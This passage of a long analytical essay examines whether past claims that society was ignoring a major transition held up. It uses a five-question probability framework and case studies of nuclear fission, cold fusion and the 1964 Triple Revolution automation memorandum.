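# The track record of claims that society is ignoring its biggest transition

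## What is claimed when someone says society is ignoring a transition

People have long accused their contemporaries of missing the most important development of their time. In *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels described an industrial revolution "the historical importance of which is only now beginning to be recognised". By then, steam engines and cotton machinery had been remaking English society for some eighty years. Engels thought the change "all the mightier, the more silently it proceeded", and complained that South Lancashire was full of marvels nobody mentioned. Others have since said much the same about atomic energy, automation and population growth, and many people now say it about artificial intelligence.

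Below, *neglect claim* means a public statement that a development will transform society and that people are giving it far too little attention. A plain forecast includes only the first half. A prediction that steam will drive most of the country's looms within twenty years is right or wrong regardless of how much attention the public gives steam. Someone giving a plain warning tells people about a danger and asks them to act, but the audience may already be attentive, as fishing towns are to gale warnings. A neglect claim need not concern a danger, since people can also overlook an opportunity.

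Anyone can use polls, newspapers and budgets to check the part of the claim about attention immediately, but the part about the development usually can't be checked until later. People who make neglect claims are tempted to skip the first check because they expect indifference, and they may take it as a sign that they are right. Indifference is weak evidence, because people are also indifferent to things that will never happen.

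Engels also shows that someone can be right about the importance of a change and wrong about what comes next. He predicted an imminent social revolution in England, but later conceded that his youthful ardour had led him to make the prediction, according to Circolo Rosselli Milano's *The Crusader as a Chronicler*.

### The five questions

Someone who makes a neglect claim is asking their audience to take attention away from something else, and that request is justified only if five things are all true.

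1. Is the development real? The device has to work, or the trend has to exist.
2. Is it as large as claimed? A real invention may change one industry when the claim was about the whole of society.
3. Is it coming as soon as claimed? A change due in sixty years calls for different action from one due in five.
4. Are people ignoring it? Much depends on which people. The public may know nothing of a project on which a government is spending heavily.
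5. Would more attention change the outcome? If nobody can prevent a development, prepare for it or steer it, noticing it earlier achieves little.

The second and third questions include the words "as claimed" because speakers often make a strong and a weak version of a claim together, and the weak one is much easier to vindicate later. For example, someone who predicts that machines will leave most people without work within ten years may also say that machines will change how people work, which could hardly turn out to be false.

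Because the claim needs a yes to all five, its probability is a product. The vertical bar in the formula means "given that":

P(all five) = P(real) × P(large | real) × P(soon | real, large) × P(ignored | real, large, soon) × P(changeable | real, large, soon, ignored)

Take a claim that looks fairly good on each question. The numbers here are invented.

| Question | Chance of a yes, given a yes to every earlier question | Chance that the claim has survived so far | Chance that it fails here |
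|---|---|---|---|
| Real? | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| As large as claimed? | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| As soon as claimed? | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ignored? | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open to change? | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

No single answer is worse than a coin toss, yet the whole claim comes out at about 11%.

Each probability has to be conditional on a yes to the earlier questions, or their product will be wrong. Someone who estimates the chance that the development is large, without first assuming that it is real, should arrive at 0.54, because that figure already includes the 10% chance that there is nothing there. By the same reasoning, the chance that it is real, large and early is 0.27. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.54 × 0.27 × 0.7 × 0.6 gives about 0.055, half the correct figure, because the same doubts are counted more than once.

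The later answers also depend on the earlier ones. If a development is large and close, some evidence of it is probably visible, so people are less likely to be ignoring it. A close date also leaves less time for attention to help. Someone who estimated the fourth and fifth answers in isolation would probably set them too high.

Multiplying the estimates can be unfair to the person making the claim, because almost anything looks unlikely after enough steps. A cautious critic who gives each of the five answers 0.8 ends at 0.33, while one who gives each 0.95 ends at 0.77, and few people have a good feel for the difference between 0.8 and 0.95. So the estimates should be as high as the evidence allows. Once several laboratories have repeated an experiment, the first estimate should be very near 1, and leaving it at 0.8 out of general caution is a mistake.

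### Why 11% may be enough

A claim that is probably wrong can still justify action. Suppose the claim concerns a loss of £1 billion, and spending £20 million now would prevent the loss if all five answers are yes. If the probability of five yeses is 11%, the expected saving is about £113 million, more than five times the cost. The spending breaks even at a probability of 2%. If prevention cost £200 million, a probability of 11% would not justify it, and it would be more sensible to look for a cheaper option or pay for better evidence on the most uncertain question.

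The 11% also leaves out some of the benefit. The table shows a 27% chance that the development is real and as large as claimed but does not arrive when predicted. Some preparations, such as trained staff or a law already passed, would still be useful when it finally arrived, though a stockpile with an expiry date would not.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because the person making the claim usually supplies the figure for the stakes and can offset any low probability by naming a bigger loss. Asking the second question partly guards against this, since a claim of a bigger loss takes more to come true and should get a lower probability. That safeguard is incomplete when the supposed loss has no upper limit. False alarms also waste money, and people who acted on one may be less willing to heed the next warning.

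### How a claim can end

A neglect claim is correct if all five answers are yes. In the best case, people take notice and are better prepared for the development than they would have been otherwise. If society does not act in time, the claim is a missed warning. If people act and prevent what the speaker predicted, it is a self-defeating warning. The predicted event never happens in that last case, so judging the claim requires asking what would have happened if people had not acted.

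A false alarm is a warning about something that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. It looks like a self-defeating warning because in both cases the predicted trouble does not occur. To tell them apart, one can check what happened in a place that ignored the warning, or ask whether the action was big and early enough to have removed the cause. Sometimes neither method settles the question.

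A claim can also be right but early, meaning that the development comes at roughly the size the speaker described, but years or decades after the predicted date. Admirers tend to count such claims as correct, and critics tend to count them as false alarms. It seems better to put them in a separate category, because a person who had staked money or a career on the date would have lost. In the example above, this outcome has a probability of 27%, more than twice that of full success.

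Hindsight distorts the record, because after a great change you can nearly always find someone who predicted it, and the prediction gets sharper in the retelling. Each historical case below therefore gives what the speaker said and when, in the original wording where it survives, then evidence from the same years of how much attention the subject was getting, and finally what happened and when. The speaker's own complaint of being ignored does not count as evidence of how much attention the subject was getting.

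### Cultural lag and chronocentrism

Most claims that society is ignoring a transition assume that institutions change more slowly than technology. The American sociologist William Ogburn named this "cultural lag" in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs and laws by which people adjust to material conditions. Inventions usually come first and the adjustments follow after a delay, which the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes as a period of disequilibrium.

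One of Ogburn's examples was forestry. Americans cleared trees freely when trees were plentiful and people were few, and they kept doing so after railways and industry had changed those conditions. Ogburn dated the conservation movement to about 1904 and thought it should have started at least 25 years earlier. He admitted that the start and end of such a lag are hard to date, especially the start, when the old custom stops being good enough.

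If Ogburn was right, neglect is normal in any society with fast-moving technology, so someone who says that people are ignoring a new machine has decent odds of being right on the fourth question. His account is much less encouraging on the fifth. His main test case was compensation for workers injured by industrial machinery. Germany had a scheme in 1884, and the American states took far longer, but Ogburn did not attribute the delay to ignorance of the idea. The general causes of lag he listed included legislatures that met only every second year, and reforms that one class needed but the whole society had to vote for. More attention might have helped win votes, but it would have done little about how rarely legislatures met.

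Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object that adapting to a technology involves decisions about what a good life and a good society are, so it is not a technical matter of catching up. People in a society described as "behind" may have seen the new technology clearly and decided that they did not want to rearrange their lives around it.

The standard objection to claims that society is ignoring a transition is that every generation thinks its own moment is special. In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles called this "chronocentrism", the belief that one's own times matter more than any others. People have also long complained that morals are collapsing. *The illusion of moral decline* (2023) opens with a complaint that sounds modern but was written by the Roman historian Livy more than 2,000 years ago. Morals can hardly have been in steep decline ever since, so the perceived decline is more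 likely an illusion. The parallel with technology is only partial, because several generations in a row could each have been right that machines were changing life faster than before.

Surveys offer some support for Fowles. Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009), in *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, asked university students in 12 countries to list the seven most important events in world history and the five most influential people of the past 1,000 years. The most recent century accounted for 72% of the events and 78% of the people. But the event they named most often was the Second World War, which ended decades before they were born, so the result has more to do with closeness in time than with their own lives. By contrast, Rubin, Rahhal and Poon (1998), in *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best*, reviewed evidence that older people place the most important world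 events in the years when they were between 10 and 30. For a seventy-year-old, that is a bias towards the past, which might lead them to underrate something new.

Philosophers have debated a stronger version of the claim that we live at a special time. Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", the period that decides how the rest of history goes. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that we do not. One of his two arguments treats us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. If humanity has thousands of centuries ahead of it, the chance that ours is the most influential is tiny before we consider any evidence. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds the definition of an influential time ambiguous. Most neglect claims do not depend on this dispute, because a development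 can be enormous, close and overlooked without making its century the most important there will ever be.

Risi et al. (2019) provide the best measurement of how well people judge the importance of their own time. They took nearly two million cables that the US State Department sent or received between 1973 and 1979, and scored each on signs that its author thought it important, such as secrecy and routing to senior officials. Then they checked which cables government historians had chosen, decades later, for the official record of American foreign policy. The historians had chosen 1,723, fewer than one in a thousand.

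In the test on the 1979 cables, the score marked 770 as historic. The historians had chosen 17 of these, and another 151 that the score missed. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American about "a kind of narcissism of the present". But the historians chose cables from the marked group at about 40 times the rate for 1979 cables in general, so the diplomats' sense of importance had some predictive value. The score is also only a rough measure of what the diplomats thought, since a cable can be secret or urgent without its author expecting historians to care.

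The team also trained a model on the earlier years, using the text of the cables as well as their labels. It did better, with 27 hits and 173 false positives, and about half of the false positives dealt with the same subjects as the hits. It still missed 141. One cable it ranked near the bottom came from a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The department had filed the cable as administrative and had not classified it, but historians later chose it for the official record.

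## Is the development real? Nuclear fission and cold fusion

Leading physicists dismissed usable atomic energy in the 1930s, and most physicists dismissed cold fusion in 1989. They were wrong about atomic energy and, on all the evidence so far, right about cold fusion. People with a rejected idea like to cite atomic energy, usually as a case of one visionary seeing what the experts could not. They usually leave out that the experts had good reasons for doubt until the end of 1938, and that the visionary had just given up by then.

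### Atomic energy before anyone could release it

In 1902 and 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working together in Montreal, explained radioactivity as the spontaneous disintegration of atoms. The process gives off far more energy than any chemical reaction, and in 1903 Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might lack only a detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) credits him with the first public warning about the new science.

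Soddy gave six free popular lectures on the subject in Glasgow in 1908 and published them as *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909). H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and a world war follows in 1956. A May 1914 review, available from Scientific American as *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, traced the bombs to Soddy's book. Wells's dates look uncanny now, but his bombs were small devices that burned indefinitely, unlike real atomic bombs.

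Atomic energy was hardly a neglected subject. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that humanity would inevitably control it, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected this too, but only after people had travelled to the moon. In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested, not very seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Robert Millikan, who ran Caltech, angrily blamed Soddy for first raising the "hobgoblin".

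All of these people agreed that atoms held the energy, but they disagreed about whether anyone could get it out. By the 1920s physicists could calculate how much there was, because the products of some nuclear reactions weigh slightly less than the ingredients, and the missing mass becomes energy. Rutherford pointed out in 1914 that every attempt to speed up radioactive decay had failed. Soddy admitted during the First World War that the energy was there but the knowledge of how to release it was "not yet".

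### What Rutherford dismissed

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, two of Rutherford's colleagues in Cambridge, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Some newspapers predicted an end to manual labour. At a scientific meeting in September 1933, Rutherford replied that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

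The remark was correct with those two qualifications, which people who retell the story tend to leave out. Each split lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Even if each proton carried as little as 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenters were putting in over 100,000 times the energy they got out. Several American scientists agreed with Rutherford in the newspapers. Ernest Lawrence in Berkeley was more hopeful and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but physicists eventually solved it another way.

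Rutherford was also less closed-minded than the anecdote implies. Around 1930 he quietly told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to national defence. In 1936 he said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to make them using little energy. That same month Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected theorist of the atom, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

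### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, was in London when Rutherford made the moonshine remark, and it annoyed him. He responded with the idea of a chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. Ten rounds of doubling give about a thousand reactions, and twenty give about a million. The reactions would supply their own projectiles, so Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply.

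Szilard took an earlier version of the idea, using charged particles, to Rutherford, who knew how rarely such particles hit anything and lost patience. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the neutron version, which he wanted kept secret. The War Office turned him down, but he persuaded the Admiralty to take the patent in February 1936. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* rates the patent a reasonably good example of such action and reports that he warned the Admiralty of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs".

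The patent looks less prophetic when read in full. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein found "a germ of rightness" in it among a good deal of confusion. Szilard did not know of any element that behaved as he needed. In one of his schemes, carbon and beryllium passed bound pairs of neutrons back and forth, but nobody had observed such a particle. In another, beryllium gave out two neutrons for each one that struck it, but that reaction uses up energy. He named uranium and thorium in a claim of March 1934, but he did not suggest that their nuclei would split, and he removed the claim from the final version.

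Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed all this. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford himself had proposed bound groups of neutrons in 1920, so Szilard was not inventing particles like a crank. That seems a fair defence of Szilard's standing as a physicist, but the main difficulty was that his whole plan depended on an element he had not found and had no particular reason to think existed.

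Szilard also wanted physicists in a few friendly countries to agree to keep dangerous results among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart 1976) quotes a 1935 letter in which he predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". His prediction explains well why societies miss things, but it would have been just as persuasive if no element could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard himself came close to concluding that none could. He spent years testing candidates, and the last promising one, indium, failed in 1938. On 21 December that year he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

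By then, evidence for the missing reaction had existed for four years. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split it without realising. They saw unfamiliar radioactivity and attributed it to new elements heavier than uranium. That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. If physicists neglected something in the 1930s, her suggestion is a better candidate than Szilard's patent, because they could have tested it with existing equipment.

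### Six weeks from discovery to confirmation

In Berlin that same December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to find out what neutrons did to uranium. They expected to find radium, which chemists isolated by extracting it together with barium and then separating the two. The radioactivity stayed with the barium, which suggested that it came from barium itself. Barium has a little over half the mass of uranium, so the nucleus had apparently broken in two. Hahn was probably the most experienced radiochemist in the world, but he and Strassmann still acknowledged in print that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them.

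Hahn had written about the puzzle to Lise Meitner, his long-time collaborator, who had escaped to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a heavy nucleus could stretch and split like a drop of liquid. They calculated that each split should release about 200 MeV, compared with a few electronvolts for the most energetic chemical reactions. The fragments would fly apart with enough energy to produce very large electrical pulses in a detector, and any laboratory with a neutron source could look for these pulses.

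| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Berlin | Hahn and Strassmann identify barium |
| 13 January 1939 | Copenhagen | Frisch detects the energetic fragments |
| 25 January | Columbia University, New York | John Dunning's group detects them, unaware of Frisch's result |
| 28 January | Carnegie Institution, Washington | Richard Roberts and a colleague detect them |
| 28 January | Johns Hopkins University, Baltimore | Two physicists detect them |

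Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris and Lawrence's in Berkeley soon did the same. Luis Alvarez read about fission in a newspaper while having his hair cut in Berkeley, and left before the barber had finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer at first gave a supposed proof that fission was impossible, but he changed his mind a few hours later when he saw the pulses, and was soon talking about bombs.

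He was not unusual. Bohr struck his forehead when Frisch told him, and said they had all been fools. The signal was large, and laboratories could run the test in a day or two without Hahn's samples or advice. The chemical and electrical evidence were also open to different errors, so a single mistake could hardly have produced both.

The chain reaction was a separate question, because it required each fission to release spare neutrons and nobody had yet seen any. Szilard, by now in New York, telegraphed the Admiralty on 26 January to reinstate his patent, and asked Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, to keep quiet about the possibility. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". By much the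 same reasoning, a claim with an 11% chance of being true can justify spending money.

Testing whether fission released neutrons was cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group and a French team found them too. In April the French team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either figure was high enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Even so, Bohr argued that spring that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country.

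Fission, a chain reaction and a bomb were each shown to be real at different dates. Fission was beyond reasonable doubt by the end of January 1939. A chain reaction looked plausible by April, and Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942. A working bomb came in July 1945. Someone who said in February 1939 that atomic bombs were certain would have been right, but without enough evidence to know it.

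### Secrecy, the Einstein letter and a slow government

Szilard spent much of that spring trying to stop physicists outside the dictatorships from publishing on neutrons. He persuaded colleagues in America, Britain and Denmark, and Fermi went along with the majority. Joliot-Curie refused. His group believed in open science and doubted that everyone would comply, and as far as they knew, the plan came from just two refugees with marginal positions in Columbia's physics department. The group published on 22 April. Within a week, German officials had held a conference on uranium and a British minister had asked for help securing Belgium's uranium.

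Weart thinks Szilard did better in 1940, when he and others persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite would suit a reactor. German physicists got their own measurement wrong and turned to a material they could never obtain enough of.

Szilard also went to the American government. With two other Hungarian physicists, Teller and Eugene Wigner, he enlisted Albert Einstein, who had not heard of the possibility of a chain reaction until Szilard explained it. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, warning that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a port and asking for an official contact between the government and the physicists. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October, after war had broken out in Europe, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

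The committee met ten days later. By Szilard's account, an army colonel said that it took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner politely asked whether the army's budget could be cut in that case, and the colonel gave in. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite and other supplies. Szilard heard nothing more for months. He recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

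*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI, summarises a study of Szilard's efforts that Katja Grace did for MIRI. She found that Szilard got several important predictions right. Whether he meant his patent to keep the technology secret or to interest the military, it did neither. His later secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project was far behind for other reasons. The letter did alert Roosevelt, but the committee it prompted does not seem to have caused the later acceleration, although accounts of the letter usually jump straight to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

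Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the timetable would probably have been much the same without the letter. In his account, the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and an emissary convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wellerstein admits that he puts this more strongly than most historians do. But the order of events supports him, because large-scale spending followed a new technical finding and came nearly three years after the letter.

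The government was slow to pay for the graphite Szilard needed, but the public had heard a lot about fission. Washington's *Evening Star* put it on the front page on 28 January 1939, and by early February newspapers and magazines across the country had covered it. The comedian Fred Allen joked about a professor waiting for a customer who wanted half an atom. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable.

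### Cold fusion had attention first

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the sun, and physicists were trying to produce it with enormous machines at many millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann passed an electric current through heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. The current drove deuterium into a palladium rod, and they reported that the rod gave off more heat than the current could account for.

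They reported heat of more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours, or more than 4 million joules in all. This was far beyond ordinary chemistry, and they argued that only a nuclear process could produce it.

A nuclear process should have left other traces. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce a neutron and a light form of helium, and about half the time a proton and tritium, which is radioactive hydrogen. The neutrons carry 2.45 MeV and the protons about 3 MeV, figures that Berkeley Lab (2026) gives for a new method of producing fusion in metals. Counting both products of each reaction, a fusion releases about 3.65 MeV on average. One watt is 6.2 × 10¹² MeV per second, and only every second fusion yields a neutron, so:

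neutrons per second for each watt ≈ 6.2 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 3.65) ≈ 850 billion

Pons and Fleischmann reported about 40,000 neutrons per second. Fusion producing even one watt of heat should have released some 20 million times as many, enough to endanger anyone standing near the jar. They knew about the gap and proposed that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. From then on the claim rested on heat measurements, which are easier to get wrong than the detection of that many neutrons.

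Few scientific claims have had more attention than cold fusion. It made international headlines (Greshko 2019), and within weeks the Utah legislature had voted $5 million for research. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment because the apparatus was cheap, and some reported success at first. The Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons but withdrew the result within days because its detector had been responding to heat. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Richard Petrasso and colleagues showed that the radiation peak Pons and Fleischmann had offered as evidence of neutrons had the wrong shape.

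At a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May, a Caltech group reported that it had found no excess heat or nuclear products, and eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the original claim dead. Britain's Harwell laboratory, which Fleischmann himself had advised, also failed to reproduce it. In November a US Department of Energy expert panel concluded that the reported heat was not convincing evidence of a useful energy source and that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. The panel advised against setting up special research centres but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments.

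The complaints of unjust neglect came afterwards. Eugene Mallove, who had been chief science writer at MIT's news office, published *Fire from Ice* in 1991 and accused MIT of mishandling its data. The engineer Charles Beaudette defended the heat measurements in *Excess Heat* in 2000. In 2004 Brian Josephson, a Nobel laureate in physics, lectured on what he called "pathological disbelief". The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* repeats the charge, saying that academics have had the subject wrong for over three decades.

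By then cold fusion did get little attention, so these writers had a point on the fourth question. But people ignored it because a great many laboratories had looked for it and found nothing. Anyone who measures neglect only by present attention will confuse an untested idea with one that failed its tests.

### The best case for cold fusion

Supporters have a serious answer to the failed replications. Michael McKubre and colleagues at SRI International, a research institute in California, ran many careful experiments in the 1990s. According to Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, they detected excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a particular threshold. If that is right, a laboratory that stayed below the threshold in 1989 would have found no excess heat, and its failure would not be evidence against cold fusion.

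That hypothesis is reasonable, and it predicts which experiments should work. But palladium is unstable at such high loading and hard to keep there long enough for a reliable measurement. Other groups therefore need to reach the threshold and see the heat every time, and they have not managed it. The threshold also doesn't explain the missing neutrons. Supporters usually propose that the heat comes from a reaction that makes ordinary helium without dangerous radiation. In known physics that reaction is extremely rare and emits a powerful gamma ray, so their explanation for the heat depends on another unexpected effect.

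Supporters also point out, correctly, that physicists' lack of a mechanism for splitting uranium in 1938 was not a good reason to deny it. Hahn and Strassmann had an experiment that other laboratories could repeat before anyone could explain it. Cold fusion could be accepted without a theory if it had an experiment like that. ISCMNS's *ARPA-E Low-Energy Nuclear Reactions Workshop Materials* stated in 2021 that, after more than 30 years of reports, there was still no widely accepted, repeatable experiment "on-demand". The workshop's organisers described a stalemate in which researchers could not get funding without good evidence, which they could not produce without funding. A true claim could stall in the same way, so better tests were worth funding.

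### The later tests

Google spent about $10 million on the first large attempt to give cold fusion a fair hearing. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) described the work of teams at several North American institutions, who tried three approaches. The first was to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters considered necessary and measure the heat. In the second, they heated metal powders in hydrogen and found no excess heat in 420 tests. In the third, they struck palladium with pulses of deuterium ions and looked for nuclear products such as tritium. None of the three produced any evidence of cold fusion.

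The powder tests are the strongest part of this work. The palladium work is less conclusive because the researchers could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations, where McKubre's threshold lies. They therefore wrote that scepticism was justified but that they could not rule the effect out entirely. That is a fair reading of their data, but most effects that nobody has been able to produce cannot be ruled out entirely either.

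The US government followed in September 2022, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research, offered about $10 million for projects of up to 30 months (ARPA-E, 2022). It chose eight teams in February 2023. The money was meant to "break the stalemate", according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). The project descriptions from ARPA-E (2025) show a sensible design. One team planned to combine neutron and gamma-ray detectors with a calorimeter able to measure millionths of a watt. Texas Tech University received $1.15 million, partly to give the other teams expert help detecting nuclear products, so that a group reporting heat would not have to judge its own evidence of fusion.

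None of the eight teams appears to have published an experiment that produces heat on demand. This is some evidence that none of them has succeeded, since a team that had would have every reason to announce it. It is weaker evidence than eight published failures would be, because researchers are often slow to write up experiments in which nothing happened.

In August 2025 *Nature* published a paper that many readers took as a comeback for cold fusion. Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded work, and his team at the University of British Columbia had built a bench-top device called the Thunderbird Reactor. It fires deuterium ions at a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loads the target with more deuterium. Applying one volt to the cell loaded as much deuterium as about 800 atmospheres of pressure would. UBC Chemistry reports that this electrochemical loading raised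 the fusion rate by an average of 15% compared with loading from the ion source alone. The team counted neutrons as evidence of fusion instead of relying on heat, which EEPower contrasts with the ambiguity of the earlier claims.

The paper supports a useful conclusion, that electrochemistry can pack more fuel into a metal and so make beam-driven fusion somewhat more frequent. It does not support Pons and Fleischmann's 1989 claim. The fusion comes from fast deuterium ions accelerated by a machine, which nobody doubted could fuse. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) points out that the device also consumes far more energy than it produces. The science writer Philip Ball calls the team vindicated, which is fair only if he means their argument that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying.

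More striking numbers followed in 2026 from researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Berkeley Lab, which had held one of the ARPA-E awards. They loaded deuterium into palladium and titanium foils. *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (Marlin, 2026), a summary of the work, gives fusion rates up to a quintillion times those of bare nuclei at energies below 2,500 electronvolts. If that holds up, metals affect fusion far more than most physicists would have guessed in 1989. But the rate for bare nuclei at such energies is so close to zero that even a quintillion times that rate may not produce useful power. And 2,500 electronvolts is about 100,000 times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature.

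The two institutions also have a method that uses alpha particles from a radioactive source to trigger fusion in metals at ordinary temperatures. Berkeley Lab lists it as a source of radiation that users can switch on and off. The fusion emits the usual neutrons and protons, which were missing in Utah.

### When an outsider could have known

On 30 January 1939, about six weeks after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, the *Evening Star* reported that laboratories in New York, Washington, Baltimore and Copenhagen had confirmed fission. That report was enough for a reader with no knowledge of physics to conclude that fission was real. Before then, an outsider could rely only on the opinions of physicists, most of whom had good reasons to doubt that anyone could use atomic energy, though they turned out to be wrong. An outsider who believed Szilard in 1934 would have been trusting a plan that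 did not work, and by the same standard would have had to trust everyone else with a similar plan.

The wait was about as long for cold fusion. The shortage of neutrons was clear within days to anyone who could do the calculation above, and the Baltimore meeting took place less than six weeks after the press conference. An outsider who couldn't follow the physics could have watched which way people were changing their minds. In 1939 sceptics of fission such as Oppenheimer were convinced once they ran or saw the experiment, while in 1989 a laboratory that had announced a confirmation of cold fusion withdrew it after checking its equipment.

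This works only for claims that many people can test separately, quickly and at modest cost. A laboratory can look for fission fragments in an afternoon, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a social trend repeats. Even for laboratory claims, a failed replication is weaker evidence when the conditions are hard to reproduce, so it was reasonable to spend $20 million re-examining cold fusion. It would also have been reasonable to give Szilard a few thousand pounds in 1934. He was firing neutrons at one element after another, and Weart notes that he had not quite reached uranium when news of fission came from Berlin.

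## Is it as large as claimed? The automation warning of 1964 and the internet

People accepted in 1964 that computers could run machine tools, and in 1993 that the internet could carry messages. They disagreed about how much would change as a result. No experiment could settle that, so the answers had to come from decades of figures on jobs, output and daily habits. Those figures are mostly consistent for the automation warning of 1964 but not for the internet, and much of the long dispute over the internet's importance has been about which figure to look at.

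### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum and warned in the covering letter of "unprecedented economic and social disorder". The 35 signers included Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, and Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* had made poverty a political issue. A retired brigadier general and a Detroit car worker also signed. Only two signers, Louis Fein and Alice Mary Hilton, worked on computers or automation for a living.

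Two of the three revolutions were nuclear weapons and the demand for human rights. The memorandum was mostly about the third, "cybernation", which meant computers combined with self-regulating machines. The signers expected cybernation to produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour.

The signers argued that in an industrial economy most people get their share of the output through a job. When machines take over the work, those who lose their jobs fall back on small welfare payments and buy less. Goods that the machines could have made then go unsold, which costs other workers their jobs. A country could therefore have idle factories and poor people at the same time, and the signers thought the United States already did. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, whether or not anyone in it worked.

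"The Triple Revolution" supported its warning with figures. Output per hour had been rising by more than 3.5% a year, well above the historical average. Unemployment had not dropped below 5.5% in the 1960s, and the paper estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official number. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry with only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". If automation reached the service industries too, as many experts expected, it said private employers would add no significant number of jobs in the coming years. It placed all this in the near future and rejected the idea that the problem was three or four generations away.

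The covering letter said that the public and the country's leaders had not grasped how large the changes were or how fast they were speeding up. This claim was hard to sustain in 1964. The same letter praised the government's new commissions on automation and economic dislocation, and the White House replied about two weeks later with a list of what Johnson was already doing. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower held a hearing on the subject that July, and The New York Review of Books later described automation as "the topic of the day". Some of the press thought the signers eccentric, and a magazine article of the time, reproduced by CESJ (2012), called them "far-out thinkers". People had noticed automation, but most thought it mattered less than the signers did.

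### The commission's answer

That August, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to look at the next ten years. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected both the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete and the complacent view that technology was causing no serious problems.

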